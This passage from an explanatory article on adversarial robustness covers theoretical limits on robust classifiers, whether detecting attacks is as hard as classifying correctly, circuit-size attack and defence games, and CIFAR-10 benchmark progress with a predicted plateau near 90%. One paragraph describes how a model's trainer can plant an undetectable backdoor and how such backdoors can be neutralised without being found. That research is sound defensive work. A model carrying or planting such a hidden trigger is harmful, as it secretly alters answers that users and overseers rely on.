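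This does not contradict Schmidt and colleagues. A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs needs thousands of examples for a guarantee that holds for every distribution, even without an attacker. Their Gaussian data are so favourable that one example is enough to classify clean inputs accurately, and an attacker removes part of that advantage.

The guarantee is not yet useful in practice for deep networks, because the VC dimension of a network with millions of weights is at least in the millions, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Computation is another obstacle, since Montasser proved that for some classes the learner must run the robust trainer at least $2^{v+1}-1$ times, no matter how many examples it has. Each run must also find the candidate with the fewest robust errors, which PGD training only approximates. Still, voting over networks trained on different subsets is easy to try,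 and Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest turning it into new forms of adversarial training.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

A learner may have enough data for a robust classifier but not enough time to compute one. Suppose every image contains its label twice, once as a faint mark that an attacker can erase, and once in encrypted form, spread over many pixels so that small changes cannot destroy it. Anyone with the key can read the encrypted label, so a robust classifier exists. Without the key, an efficient learner can only use the faint mark, although a learner with unlimited time could try every key.

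Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) review research on such tasks in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*. In 2019, Sébastien Bubeck and co-workers constructed tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient learner can find it, and Akshay Degwekar and co-workers proved similar results from cryptographic assumptions. These constructions prove that such hardness is possible, but the labels of photographs are not encrypted, so the results may not apply to them. People also learn to recognise objects robustly, though evolution may help them.

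Computational limits can also help the defender. Sanjam Garg and co-workers used digital signatures to build classifiers that efficient attackers cannot fool, for tasks where an attacker with unlimited time could fool any classifier. In other settings, efficient attackers do as much damage as unlimited ones.

### Detecting an attack or answering correctly

A defender could also refuse to answer when an input looks suspicious. In 2022 Florian Tramèr proved that, with unlimited computation, doing this reliably for small perturbations is about as hard as finding the right label. Suppose a detector rejects every harmful change of up to $\varepsilon$. Given an input that an attacker has moved by at most $\varepsilon/2$, the defender searches within another $\varepsilon/2$ for any input that the detector accepts, and returns its label. The search always succeeds, because the clean original is within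 reach. Whatever it finds is within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so the detector would have rejected it if its label were wrong. If a defence can detect attacks at 8/255, then a classifier robust at 4/255 must exist. But nobody can search all the images within that distance, so detection may still be easier in practice.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss limit the computing power of both attacker and defender, measured as the number of logic gates in their circuits. The attacker may send any inputs, not just slightly altered ones, but must avoid changing how often the defender flags inputs as suspicious. They prove that every classification task that can be learned within a set limit on circuit size has a single attack of size about $S$ that fools all defenders much smaller than $\sqrt S$, a single defence of size about $S$ that withstands all attackers much smaller than $\sqrt S$, or both.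 For example, if $S$ is a trillion gates, the attack or defence works against opponents with far fewer than a million.

The proof treats attack and defence as a game between small circuits, in which one side must have a good mixed strategy. If the defenders win, the defence is to publish an ordinary classifier and flag some of the inputs that the winning mixed strategy labels differently. An image has only one right label, so when the two disagree, at least one is wrong.

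The guarantees are weak in absolute terms. In one version, the attack makes every small defender wrong on 21% of inputs while changing the flag rate by at most 0.02. The defence there only ensures that an attacker either causes errors on at most 54% of inputs or changes the flag rate by at least 0.001. Detecting a change that small could take around a million inputs.

For tasks with many valid answers, such as generating text, disagreement no longer indicates an error. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues constructed a task of this kind that has neither a universal attack nor a fixed defence when the computing gap is slightly below quadratic. A defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can still answer correctly. This proves that computation at test time can help in principle, as designers of purification defences hope. In practice, Francesco Croce and co-workers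 found in 2022 that none of the test-time defences they examined improved on fixed ones under adaptive attack.

A defender can sometimes correct a model's errors even when no one can detect their cause. Shafi Goldwasser and co-workers showed in 2022 how someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor, a secret way to change its answers, that no efficient test can find. In 2024 they removed the effect of such backdoors without finding them, for models that should compute a linear function or a low-degree polynomial. If $f$ should be linear, the defender can compute $f(x)$ as $f(x+r)-f(r)$ with a random $r$, so the model receives two random-looking inputs instead of the attacker's. This method relies on having such an identity, and nobody knows one for recognising dogs.

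### The plateau near 90%

None of these theorems predicts a number for CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates one by fitting the loss under attack to the formula

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants, two of which also depend on how realistic the generated training images are. However large $N$ and $D$ become, the loss never falls below $E$. Even with perfectly realistic generated images, this corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting there would take the thousands of years of supercomputer time mentioned earlier, or about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations.

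The best network in the study reached 73.71% under AutoAttack. The table shows how percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has changed. The first two results under attack are for PGD, and the other two are for AutoAttack.

| Network | Extra training images | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | None | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 89.7 | 62.5 |
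| *Adversarial Robustness Limits*, 2024 | Hundreds of millions of generated images | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Generated images | 95.76 | 74.97 |

The highest robust accuracy in Bunzel's 2026 comparison is 75.28%, 0.3 points above Wu and colleagues' result. Clean and robust accuracy have risen together since 2017, so an unavoidable trade-off between them cannot have been the main obstacle for the earlier networks. Wu and colleagues' clean accuracy is less than four points below that of the best ordinary network. But robust accuracy rose by less than two points between the 2024 result and Bunzel's comparison, which fits the prediction that further gains will be slow.

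The 2024 study also tested whether people could classify the 2,629 attacked images that fooled its best network. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 rated the images. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that too few raters could recognise the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the network.

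The close match between 90.46% and the predicted plateau may be partly luck. The formula extrapolates from networks with at most about 74% robust accuracy, and three colleagues are a very small sample. They also mislabelled some of the images before the attack, so the noise does not explain all their errors. But the attack targeted a network, and noise designed to fool people might have fooled them more often.

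The invalid images also weaken the argument from well-separated classes. If a change of 8/255 can turn a picture of one animal into a recognisable picture of another, images of different classes can be much closer together than any such pair in the dataset. A classifier that agreed with people on these images would score lower, because the benchmark keeps the original label.

Removing the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. A gap of 17 points remains on images that people can still recognise, so changed labels explain only part of the shortfall. The list of removed images applies only to attacks on this network, since an attack on another network would produce different images.
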